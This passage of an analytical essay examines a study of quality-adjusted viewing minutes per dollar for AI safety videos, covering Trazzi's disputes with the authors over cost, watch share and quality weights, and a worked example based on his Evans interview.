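By this method, a good AI safety channel produces 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. For comparison, Abramovitch and Chen estimated that a dollar spent promoting existing videos on YouTube buys about eight minutes of viewing, before adjusting for quality. Videos of 5 to 30 minutes did well, as did channels that earn money. Long podcasts and very short clips, the two formats Trazzi has used most, did worse.

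One of Trazzi's two entries in the study is for his TikTok clips, which are separate from the 52-video project. Abramovitch dated the first clip to 15 June 2025, ten months after the last podcast episode, and donors paid for the clips through a different Manifund page. Trazzi explained in *Why I'm Posting AI-Safety-Related Clips On TikTok* (2025) that he was trying to reach younger people who don't watch long YouTube videos.

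The other entry covers The Inside View's whole YouTube channel and gives it a combined quality weight of 0.2. It includes the 2024 videos but has no separate figure for them. A reader who used the study's spreadsheet to calculate plain views per dollar got 7 for The Inside View, the same as for Robert Miles's channel, and 217 for the TikTok clips. That measure also doesn't show whether the 2024 videos did better or worse than those from 2022.

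The study isn't entirely independent either. Chen had given money to the 52-video project, the film and the TikTok channel. Abramovitch had criticised the TikTok request in August 2025, writing that he could get four or five times the impact by having students or people in poorer countries do the work. In the discussion under the study, he said that he and Chen had planned the study before Trazzi made that request. Both invited readers to enter their own weights, so a sceptical reader can at least see what the result depends on.

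### Trazzi's reply

Trazzi replied the next day, thanking them for the attempt and disputing much of the data. His largest complaint was that the study underestimated his TikTok viewing time by a factor of ten. Abramovitch answered that he had asked Trazzi for viewer minutes, received views, and estimated the rest. Trazzi said that he had been away from his laptop, that publication was planned for the same day, and that Abramovitch hadn't followed up.

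They also disagreed about cost. The study counted $24,000 for the TikTok work, while Trazzi wanted to count only the four weeks covered by his new grant, at $2,000 each. Abramovitch refused and said the figure should really be $26,000, for all 13 weeks since the first clip. His reason was that creators could otherwise improve their scores for a while by not paying themselves. Trazzi then redid the sum with the higher cost and 4.15 million minutes, and got 160 minutes per dollar where the study had 18. (In his first reply he called the 18 quality-adjusted, but the arithmetic only works if it is plain viewing time.)

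Abramovitch's argument about cost is more convincing, and it also applies to the 2024 videos, because Trazzi may have done some of that work unpaid.

Another of Trazzi's corrections was unfavorable to his own interviews. He thought 33% was far too high an estimate of how much of a podcast people watch, since viewers watched an average of only 12% of his most viewed ones, compared with about 40% of a good 12-minute video. Abramovitch replied that he had started making better estimates for different lengths but stopped once creators began sending him real data.

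The most important dispute for the 52-video project is about quality. Trazzi pointed out that a weight of 0.2 made a minute of his channel worth one-sixtieth of a minute of Miles's, even though one of Trazzi's most watched videos was an interview with Miles. He also noted that The Cognitive Revolution, which the study rated 12 times higher than his channel, had republished his Evans interview. This is a good argument for rating the Evans interview higher, but a much weaker one for rating the AI therapist series higher.

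Abramovitch defended the high weight for Miles by saying that he had asked roughly 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched, and all of them named Miles first. Three had told him they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. He conceded that his sample leaned towards people in San Francisco and in AI safety, because he had found most of them at two local gathering places. His criticism of Trazzi's fidelity concerned reposted clips from other people's podcasts, so it doesn't apply to Trazzi's own interviews or paper walkthroughs.

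Trazzi proposed a weight of 2.7 for his channel, from an audience score of 6, a fidelity score of 0.45 and full marks for alignment with his own values. For the audience score, he cited the high prices advertisers paid to appear on his videos, and said that quite a few people, some from programmes like MATS, had told him they discovered AI safety through the podcast. Abramovitch had used the same kind of evidence for Miles, though Trazzi was reporting it about himself. Another commenter agreed that 0.2 looked unreasonable, guessing that such a specialised channel would attract people already interested in AI safety.

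An audience like that is valuable for keeping future researchers informed, but less so for bringing in newcomers like Holmes. The formula uses one audience score for both purposes. Trazzi later argued that viewing time is the wrong measure if the goal is to get people to act, and proposed counting the viewers who do something as a result, such as writing to a politician.

### The formula applied to one 2024 video

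The Evans interview is the best example to use because its length is public and it fits the original proposal well. The Inside View's notes to *Owain Evans* also link to the Manifund project. The number of views and the cost below are assumptions, so the result is an illustration rather than an estimate.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 5,000 | Assumed |
| Length | 136 minutes | Published length |
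| Share watched | 12% | Assumed, from Trazzi's average for his most viewed podcasts |
| Quality weight | 0.2 or 2.7 | The study's weight for the channel, or Trazzi's own |
| Cost | $2,000 | Assumed, one week at the rate he asked for in 2025 |

Multiplying the first three rows gives about 82,000 minutes of viewing, or 41 per dollar. That becomes 8 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar with the study's weight and 110 with Trazzi's. A donor who counted only donations might put the cost at $376, which is the $9,769 given for the videos divided by the 26 items from March to August 2024. The per-dollar results would then all be about five times higher.

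We don't know how many views the interview really got, and this is the main unknown, so it is more useful to ask how many it would have needed to match a benchmark. One benchmark that doesn't rely on the quality weights is the figure in Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* of about 120 viewer minutes per dollar for AI safety videos.

| Target per dollar | Quality weight | Views needed |
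|---|---|---|
| 120 plain viewer minutes | None | 14,700 |
| 150 quality-adjusted minutes | Trazzi's 2.7 | 6,800 |
| 150 quality-adjusted minutes | The study's 0.2 | 91,900 |

The Evans interview could have matched a good AI safety channel with fewer than half of the Leahy interview's 16,000 views, using Trazzi's own weight. Using the study's weight, it would have needed more than twice as many views as any interview he listed in the proposal.
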